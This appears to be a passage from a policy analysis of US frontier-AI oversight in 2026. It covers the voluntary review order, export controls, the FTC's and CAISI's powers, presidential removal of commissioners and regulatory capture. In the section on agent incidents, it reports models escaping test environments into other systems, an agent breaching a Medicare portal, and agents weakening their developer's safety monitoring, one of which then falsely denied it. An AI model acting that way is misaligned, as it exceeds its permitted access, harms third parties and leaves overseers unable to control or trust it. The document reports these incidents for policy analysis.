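Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May for the executive order on voluntary review because he disliked the text, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access to new models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June asks for no more than 30 days.

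The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The review has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
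2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage can last. The agencies consult his chief of staff, among other officials, about the review as a whole, but the NSA's director does not have to consult her about the threshold.

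The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer only bars officials from using that section of the order as authority for a licensing system. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so Lutnick did not violate the order when he turned to export controls ten days later. A company also cannot enforce the disclaimer in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

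The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the government review. Developers can decline to take part, the threshold may leave out models that matter, and 30 days may be too short to find serious problems. The government would also be gathering sensitive details about the most powerful models in one place, creating a target for foreign spies. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

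### The unpublished framework

Trump gave the agencies until 1 August to write the detailed framework, and they met the deadline. The White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

In early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the undisclosed framework. Days later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers on 6 October.

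Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had read the review rules, while developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A large company that has seen the threshold for review can plan a launch around it, but a small one may spend months on a model without knowing whether the NSA will want to examine it. The small company also cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.

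Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress asks whether the framework stops American developers from sharing their models with foreign governments, a question the secrecy leaves open. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release. If the framework rules out such help, the public loses expert testers who don't answer to the White House.

### The order and accord of 29 September

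The executive order that Trump signed on 29 September tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It added nothing to the review.

The accord Trump signed the same day with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia has more to do with safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, none of which is government review. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

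Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The deadlines the White House published on 3 December concern the outside auditors.

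### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, an activity is illegal without an official's permission, and anyone who goes ahead without it faces a penalty. Fable 5 was subject to such a system from 12 to 30 June. Lutnick required a licence and threatened prosecution, and Fable stayed unavailable until the government lifted the requirement. His power formally covered only foreign users, but Anthropic could not separate them from Americans, so he controlled whether anyone could use Fable.

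GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would launch the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In effect, OpenAI asked for permission and waited nearly two weeks for it. No official is known to have threatened a penalty, but none needed to, because Anthropic's models were still under export controls when OpenAI agreed.

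The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did, because the president now effectively decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress never explicitly gave him that authority. The think tank mainly fears abuse. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while a favoured rival launched. It offers these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened. It also concedes that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wrote both this analysis and the later one on Lawfare, so they are not independent opinions, but the right-leaning Foundation for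 American Innovation reached a similar conclusion.

The administration denies that it approves private companies' releases. It can point to the order's disclaimer and the White House's description of the review as a way for companies "to voluntarily share cutting-edge cyber models". On this view, the Fable order responded to a specific security report and ended once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. OpenAI was cooperating on a model with obvious security implications, and called the limited launch a "short-term step". Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. The government's testers may find flaws that the developer missed, and an early warning to banks and hospitals can prevent attacks that the public would blame on the model's maker.

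Both cases that critics cite date from June and early July, before the framework existed. They show that the administration was able to hold back a model and that a leading developer would wait for its consent, but not that every frontier model now needs that consent. Better evidence would be whether a developer that declined the review and launched anyway then received an export-control letter. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders might not find out either way.

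In one respect Anthropic was worse off than a licence holder, which can usually rely on its licence and can demand reasons and a hearing before an agency revokes it. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before the launch and, according to an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, had received approval, but it lost the model three days after the launch. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process that Congress has written into law and that is based on technical facts. It objected that Lutnick had used this power in June without such a process.

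### How much needs to stay secret

The administration has said little about why it keeps the framework secret, so supporters have to base their case for secrecy mostly on the order. Trump classified the hacking test. Publishing its tasks would help hackers and let developers train their models to do well or badly on them. Publishing a precise threshold is less risky, but a developer could try to keep a model's measured ability just below it. Details of a jailbreak are dangerous to publish while it still works, and evidence about a foreign intelligence service may expose whoever supplied it.

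These are good reasons to withhold test questions, techniques and sources, but they don't justify keeping developers or members of Congress from finding out which officials take part, how long a review may last, what a company can do if it disagrees, or how the government chooses trusted partners. On 30 June, Anthropic published a fairly full account of the Fable jailbreak. It described the kind of request involved, the kind of result and how well the fix worked, but withheld the prompts. Officials could describe their own decisions in about as much detail.

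Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to rule out. If the administration treated every company alike, publishing the criteria would help prove it. Classified briefings for the relevant committees of Congress would be a reasonable compromise for the most sensitive parts, and the four House members offered Lutnick this option in their June letter.

### Whom the order and the review protect

| Question | The export-control order of June | The voluntary review |
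|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary, without review by other agencies | The NSA's director sets the threshold; the developer decides whether to take part |
| On what evidence | A reported jailbreak, described to Anthropic verbally | Classified tests of hacking ability |
| Who can check it | Courts, on narrow grounds; Congress can ask questions | Almost nobody outside the government and the companies involved |
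| Whom it is meant to protect | The United States, against foreign military intelligence | Government systems and critical infrastructure, against hackers |

The June order protected Americans from domestic criminals only by accident. Lutnick's powers concern foreigners, so an American extortionist could lawfully have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. The shutdown also took a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems. The public did gain a stronger safeguard, but if Anthropic's tests are right, several other models would still do what it guards against.

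The voluntary review could do more for the public. If hospitals, banks and water companies get a model before attackers do, they can find and repair flaws in their own systems, which benefits their patients and customers even though those people have no say in the process. Trump's order also created a clearinghouse in which the government and companies share newly found flaws and coordinate repairs, and it lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help.

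The order tells the agencies to measure only a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order does not require anyone to examine whether a model deceives its users, gives dangerous medical advice or harms children, or how it might affect employment. CAISI tests models for some other national-security risks under separate agreements, but it cannot make a developer take part. The September accord mentions biological and chemical threats but leaves the companies to police them.

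Another gap is that a model can do damage before its developer has any plans to release it. The review takes place shortly before release, when the developer may already have been running the model internally for months. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

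## What civilian regulators can do and have done

Civilian agencies can test models before launch under an agreement, or investigate after something has gone wrong. The two that matter most for frontier models are CAISI and the FTC. CAISI has technical experts but no legal power. The FTC can enforce the law, but it has to address the dangers of AI with a 1914 statute that Congress passed to keep trade honest.

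### The FTC's powers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. A practice can be unfair without a false statement, but the test is stricter. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury.

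The FTC can act even when the people harmed are not the company's customers. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), an appeals court upheld the FTC's case against a website that sold other people's confidential phone records. This matters for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, because they can harm people who have never used them.

FTC investigators usually begin with a civil investigative demand, a subpoena that a court can enforce. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the commission question companies for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. If the FTC finds a violation, it normally settles the case with a consent order, in which the company accepts restrictions that often last 20 years.

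The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, but it can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks an existing order or rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the FTC's quickest way to win refunds for customers. A first case against an AI developer would therefore mostly serve to establish an order, and the FTC could seek fines if the developer later broke it.

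The Federal Trade Commission uses the same staff to police fraud, privacy and mergers across most of the economy. Congress gave the commission about $425 million for the 2025 financial year. In May 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a House subcommittee that he planned to cut the staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100.

### What the FTC has done about AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases have concerned exaggerated claims by small companies. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate, but it was 53 per cent accurate in tests on general text. The FTC issued final orders against both companies in 2025. Such cases are fairly easy to prove because investigators can compare a claim with a measurement. There is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is safe, and as far as is publicly known,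 the FTC has never sued a frontier developer over model safety.

The FTC has asked frontier developers for information. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a long demand that focused on marketing. According to *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the commission asked for every advertisement or public statement about what OpenAI's products could do and how accurate they were, every disclosure of their risks, and any research into what consumers understood about them. No public case against OpenAI is known to have resulted.

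In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they run companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. It asked how they limit harm to children, what they tell users and parents, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from the conversations. All three commissioners then in office voted for the study. A study can inform a later lawsuit or a new law, but it doesn't let the FTC order a company to change anything. Studies can also be slow. The FTC began a similar one of social-media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

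The FTC has also withdrawn an order. Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. In 2024, under a Democratic majority, the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, and the company agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews. Ferguson and another Republican commissioner dissented. On 22 December 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the commission cancelled the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the first FTC action to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for the agency to review its past orders and change any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

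In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that a supplier is responsible for its customers' deception if it gives them misleading marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that they will use the product to break the law. Rytr's service could help an honest customer draft a genuine review. The 2024 complaint noted that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but did not allege that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of any.

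This reasoning is reasonable, since someone can also write a fake review in a word processor. It is weakest for the heavy users, because an honest customer seldom has thousands of purchases to review. A company with records of such use arguably has reason to know that something is wrong. Ferguson had made the same legal argument in September 2024, before Trump won the election, so his view predates the Action Plan, which gave him an occasion to act on it.

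The Rytr decision means that the current FTC won't treat a frontier developer's model as unlawful merely because someone might misuse it. The decision doesn't give the same assurance to a developer that knows what a particular customer is doing, and large developers often know because they monitor their systems for misuse. A later commission could also return to the broader theory, because no court has ruled on it in this case.

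### CAISI's agreements, budget and leadership

MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, and that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These cover evaluations before deployment and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

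Voluntary testing has found security problems. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI's researchers had discovered two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated its user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Companies have good reason to welcome findings like these. The testing agreements are less useful when acting on a result would mean cancelling a launch, because the developer can decline to share the model or release it anyway.

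CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News. In April 2026 officials hired a CAISI director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would stand in. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

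CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The reports helped the public more directly than the rest of CAISI's work because someone choosing a model for a school or a clinic could read them. CAISI's findings are now private, so they help only the developers and officials who receive them.

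CAISI is moving closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would transfer to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. The November story, which relies on two unnamed former officials, describes a looser arrangement in which the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

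A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. That is plausible because, if Anthropic's account of June is right, CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards while their own department was keeping the model off the market. Testers who work near the people making such decisions may be harder to overlook, and ABC News reports that some people hope the move will bring CAISI more money. Critics quoted in the same story worry that officials will alter or soften findings to please the technology industry, though the story gives no example of this. But as long as CAISI publishes nothing, nobody outside the government can compare its testers' findings with the White House's decisions.

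Regulators of particular industries have stronger powers over AI in their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a manufacturer may sell AI software that diagnoses disease. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. It can also order recalls and require operators of driverless cars to report accidents. These agencies examine the finished product, not the general-purpose model inside it. If a flaw in a frontier model caused problems in both a hospital's software and a car, each agency could demand a fix to the product it regulates, but neither could easily make the developer fix the model.

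### The agent incidents of 2026 as a test

Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents had misbehaved, most of them from May or June. In June one agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data. According to Information Age, the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The publication also reported that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but the incident was "completely unacceptable". On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases in which an agent had treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken OpenAI's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

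These incidents are a good test of federal oversight because nobody disputes that they happened. OpenAI reported them itself, though no federal law on AI safety required it to.

The FTC appears to be the only federal regulator that has confirmed an investigation. On 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, but declined to say more, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the investigation began that summer. It also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) adds that the investigation started before a widely reported incident with an unreleased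 OpenAI model, so the incident cannot have prompted it.

On 14 October the FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi's Axios report *Scoop* (2026) cites a person familiar with the demands, who said each ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The same person said the agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later and to make senior executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also reported the subpoenas. By early December the investigation had produced no publicly known complaint, settlement or report. Seven weeks is a short time for a case of this size, so the lack of a public result is weak evidence about whether the FTC will act.

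The interest in marketing suggests a deception case. If a company told customers that its safeguards were reliable while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could use the method it used against Workado. But many of the incidents involved unreleased models, and a promise about a product on sale may not cover an experiment that customers knew nothing about.

An unfairness case would address the conduct itself. The reasoning in the Rytr decision would not protect the developers here, because no customer had misused a tool. The developer was running its own agent when the agent broke into someone else's system. Owners of a hacked website could hardly have avoided the harm, and the Act can cover injuries abroad if an important part of the conduct took place in the United States. The FTC would have more trouble showing that consumers had suffered a substantial injury. An agent that enters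 a database and copies nothing may not have caused an injury the Act recognises, even if it easily could have.

The commission would then have to write an order specific enough to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that told a laboratory to make its data security "reasonable", because the laboratory could not tell exactly what it had to do. An order about AI testing would need to specify details such as which network connections a developer must cut and how quickly it must report a breakout. No federal agency has written binding standards like these for the FTC to adopt, and CAISI, which has the expertise to help, has lost much of its leadership.

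Other federal bodies had weaker powers. CAISI could not demand an agent's logs. The FBI and the Justice Department investigate hacking, but the main federal statute punishes intentional break-ins, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI had intended what the agent did. In October, after an incident involving Anthropic and government systems, Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. A developer would not break any law by ignoring the mandate, though it might reasonably fear how the Pentagon or the Commerce Department would respond.

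### The president's control over regulators

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the White House. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party, and the law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner.

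Trump ended this arrangement in 2025. In February he signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to send important draft regulations to the White House for review before publishing them. The order also lets the White House budget director set performance standards for these agencies and adjust how they spend their money, and it bars their staff from taking legal positions that contradict the president or the attorney general. In March Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*).

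Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which were bound by the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled that precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president alone, so anyone else who uses part of that power must answer to the president, who must be free to remove them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues in the name of the United States, and the majority considered all of these executive acts.

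The ruling covers only the FTC, but many other commissions have similar protections that may now be invalid. On the same day, the court kept the protections for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with the court's two other liberals, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. The majority left open the extent to which a president can remove officials below the top rank. The answer might determine whether a future AI regulator's chief scientist has any more protection than its chairman.

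The main argument for presidential control is that voters, who cannot remove an FTC commissioner, can vote against a president whose FTC ignored a dangerous product. If commissioners were independent, a president could blame them for inaction, and they could blame Congress for a lack of money. A president can also coordinate agencies that each know part of the problem. The FTC can compel testimony about an AI incident, CAISI can interpret the technical evidence, and the NSA can say whether a foreign government exploited the incident.

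The FTC was not especially bold with frontier developers even when it was independent. It questioned OpenAI in 2023, when commissioners still had legal protection from removal, but apparently did not bring a case. Its broadest known investigation of the industry began in 2026, under a chairman loyal to Trump.

The argument for insulating the commission from the president is that a president often has a stake in the company under investigation. Trump's administration has tried to exclude Anthropic from government work, asked OpenAI to delay a product, and signed an accord with both. Ferguson attended the signing, according to Stan, and then became one of the leaders of a task force that works with the companies he was investigating. A lenient result might look like a reward for signing, and a harsh one against Anthropic might look like a continuation of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Ferguson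 may be entirely fair, but that will be harder for him to prove than for a chairman the president could not dismiss. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Slaughter told NPR before the ruling that it was vital for the court to preserve the commission's independence.

Insulation also kept members of both parties on the FTC. When the commission approved the original Rytr order, the two Republicans published dissents. The commission cancelled that order a year later, when it had only two members, both Republicans, and nobody was left to write the opposing view. A dissent does not change the result, but a court, a journalist or a later commission can use it to find weaknesses in the majority's reasoning.

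Congress can still make presidential control harder to abuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. Under a supermajority rule, a president's appointees would need at least one vote from the other party. But that rule would also let a minority block action against a dangerous model, and a commission with too few members for a quorum could not act.

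CAISI never had this kind of protection. Its director works within a cabinet department, and no statute stopped officials from firing the director they had just hired in April. Its independence depended on NIST's reputation for neutral measurement, and outsiders can check that neutrality only if the work is published.

### What the public can do when an agency does nothing

A company can ask a court to review an FTC order against it, but someone who objects to the lack of an order has far fewer options. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners awaiting execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs the agency had never approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

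The court reasoned that an agency has to decide which violations deserve its limited staff and which cases it is likely to win, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess those decisions. An agency that doesn't act also isn't using its coercive power over anyone, so a court has less to restrain. Prosecutors have similar freedom not to bring charges.

Congress can overcome the presumption with a statute that tells the agency when it must act, which gives judges a standard to apply. The court also left open whether the presumption holds when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its legal duties. Challengers seldom succeed on that ground, since an agency that brings even a few cases can deny having abandoned its duties.

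A request for a new rule has better prospects. Anyone may petition a federal agency to make one, and the agency must briefly explain a refusal. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed a challenge to such a refusal. The Environmental Protection Agency had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it preferred voluntary programmes and did not want to weaken the president's position in foreign negotiations. The court ruled five to four that the agency had to base its reasons on the statute's question of whether the gases endanger public health or welfare. But it described such review as extremely limited and highly deferential.

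An agency can avoid giving reasons by not answering a petition. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court order an agency to do something it has "unreasonably delayed", but only if the law requires the agency to take that particular step, as the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Judges then consider how long the agency has taken, whether Congress set a deadline, whether people's health is at risk and what other work would have to wait. They tolerate long delays, and an appeals court did not order the Environmental Protection Agency to answer campaigners' 2007 petition about the pesticide chlorpyrifos until 2015.

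### A petition to the FTC about a frontier model

Suppose that an AI agent sold to the public has twice broken into the websites of small clinics while doing ordinary tasks for its users. A patients' charity asks the FTC to sue the developer, and the FTC does not reply. If the charity sued to force the FTC to act, it would almost certainly lose because of *Heckler*. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the commission must bring a case when it has reason to believe that a company has broken the law and thinks a case would be "to the interest of the public", so the commission decides whether to act.

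The charity could instead petition for a rule. It might ask the FTC to declare that selling an agent without first testing it in a sealed environment, or hiding a breakout from the people affected, is an unfair practice. The commission would have to respond eventually, but no statute gives it a deadline, and the petition would most likely stall at this stage. A lawsuit over the delay would probably fail in the first year or two, and the developer might replace the model several times in that period.

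If the FTC refused, it could say that AI changes too quickly for a fixed rule and that it prefers to judge each case separately. This is a much better answer than the one the Environmental Protection Agency gave in 2003, because Congress said that the EPA "shall" regulate pollutants it judges dangerous, but that the FTC "may" make rules about unfair practices. A court would probably accept the FTC's explanation unless the FTC had ignored the charity's evidence altogether.

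The charity would also need standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could do something about. Massachusetts had an advantage in 2007 because the Supreme Court gives states special consideration, and the state was losing coastline to rising seas. A patient who fears that an agent will expose her records would face the same obstacle as the people who feared wiretapping in *Clapper*. A clinic that an agent had already hacked would be a stronger plaintiff, but it would still have to show a real risk of another attack, because a future rule would not remedy the last one.

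If the clinic joined the case and won, the judge would normally send the petition back to the FTC for a better explanation rather than write the rule or order the commission to adopt it. The FTC could then refuse again for a different reason.

If the commission agreed to make the rule, it would have to show that the practice was prevalent, publish two rounds of notices and offer an informal hearing. Its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took from December 2021 to February 2024, which was quick by its standards. The White House would review an important AI rule before publication, and the president could fire any commissioner who insisted on the rule. The developer could then challenge it in court without the standing problems the charity had faced.

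## Regulatory capture and other explanations of inaction

A developer can challenge an FTC rule in court far more easily than a patients' charity can make the FTC write one. Economists use a similar imbalance to explain why regulators may end up serving the companies they oversee. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Some critics say AI developers have done this in Washington. Others, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, say Anthropic is attempting it by asking for safety rules.

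### Why five firms can outweigh 300 million people

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. His paper became the standard reference on capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took a key step in his argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a compact group organises more easily than a scattered one.

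Suppose Congress is choosing between a strict and a weak rule on AI security. The weak rule would save five firms $200 million each, or $1 billion in total. It would cost 300 million people $5 each, or $1.5 billion in total, perhaps through fraud. The country would be $500 million worse off.

A lobbying campaign that would raise the chance of the weak rule by ten percentage points is worth up to $20 million to each firm. Preventing that increase is worth 50 cents to each member of the public, less than the value of the time it takes to write to a senator. The firms therefore lobby and the public does not. This requires no bribery, and members of Congress may sincerely believe they have listened to everyone who cared.

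The firms could still lose if someone organised the public. If one person in a hundred gave a dollar, a campaign group would have $3 million. A politician might also win votes by attacking the rule. Other businesses may also oppose the firms, since a bank that expects to lose $50 million to hackers has reason to hire lobbyists. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, names education, healthcare, law and the media among the established interests that might try to influence such a regulator.

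The example also assumes the losses are small and certain. Some of the harms people fear from frontier models are unlikely but enormous, and voters may ignore those for years and then demand action all at once.

### Information, jobs and a shared outlook

Regulators also depend on companies for information. A developer knows how its model behaved in testing and what a safeguard would cost, and it can choose which of those facts to share. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this advantage, together with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, makes AI especially prone to capture.

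People also move between government and industry, a pattern known as the revolving door. An official who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it, and one who used to work there may still share its assumptions. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, before he became Trump's science adviser. Sriram Krishnan joined Trump's White House from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Tarun Chhabra went the other way, from Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most of them have worked in the industry, so these moves alone are poor evidence of favouritism.

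Officials can also absorb an industry's way of thinking without noticing, which scholars call cultural capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created a federal railway commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged, while satisfying the public's demand for supervision. Scholars have quoted his letter for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

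### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, specifically enough for someone else to argue that the account is wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted with that aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

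Showing that a rule benefits an industry, or that someone had a motive, is not enough to prove regulatory capture. A good rule may benefit an industry as a side effect. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases, because companies' efforts to influence regulators are hard to document, but they think people claim capture too often.

Carpenter and Moss separate weak capture, in which the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. Stigler mostly worried about rules that kept competitors out. In recent decades the more common complaint has been that companies weaken or remove rules that protect the public. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and most complaints about AI policy are of this kind.

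The hardest step in showing that regulators have been captured by the AI industry is defining the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket measuring it by the statutes Congress has passed, then asking whether officials serve the industry instead of those statutes. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, so officials who do little about it are not defying one. A critic could use another measure, such as what voters tell pollsters they want, but would have to defend that choice.

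Elections complicate the second and third steps. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to be capture when voters have endorsed it than when an agency starts it on its own. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so. Industry donors may have influenced the platform, but Trump's voters could read it before the election.

### What researchers have found about AI policy

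Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The interviewees, mostly in the United States, included a congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about the industry's influence. Their main fear was that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all.

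Interviewees most often mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and includes, for example, deciding which risks officials talk about. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Wei showed interviewees a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some of these answers. The interviews are also almost three years old, so they describe a time when Congress was holding its first hearings on the technology and the reporting duty Biden had imposed was in force.

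Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a series of hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Senators chose whom to invite, so this is better evidence that they relied on industry for information than that companies forced their way in.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* whether companies also dominate the written record. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. They tested this method against comments that people had labelled. After adjusting for length, comments from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those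 from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often.

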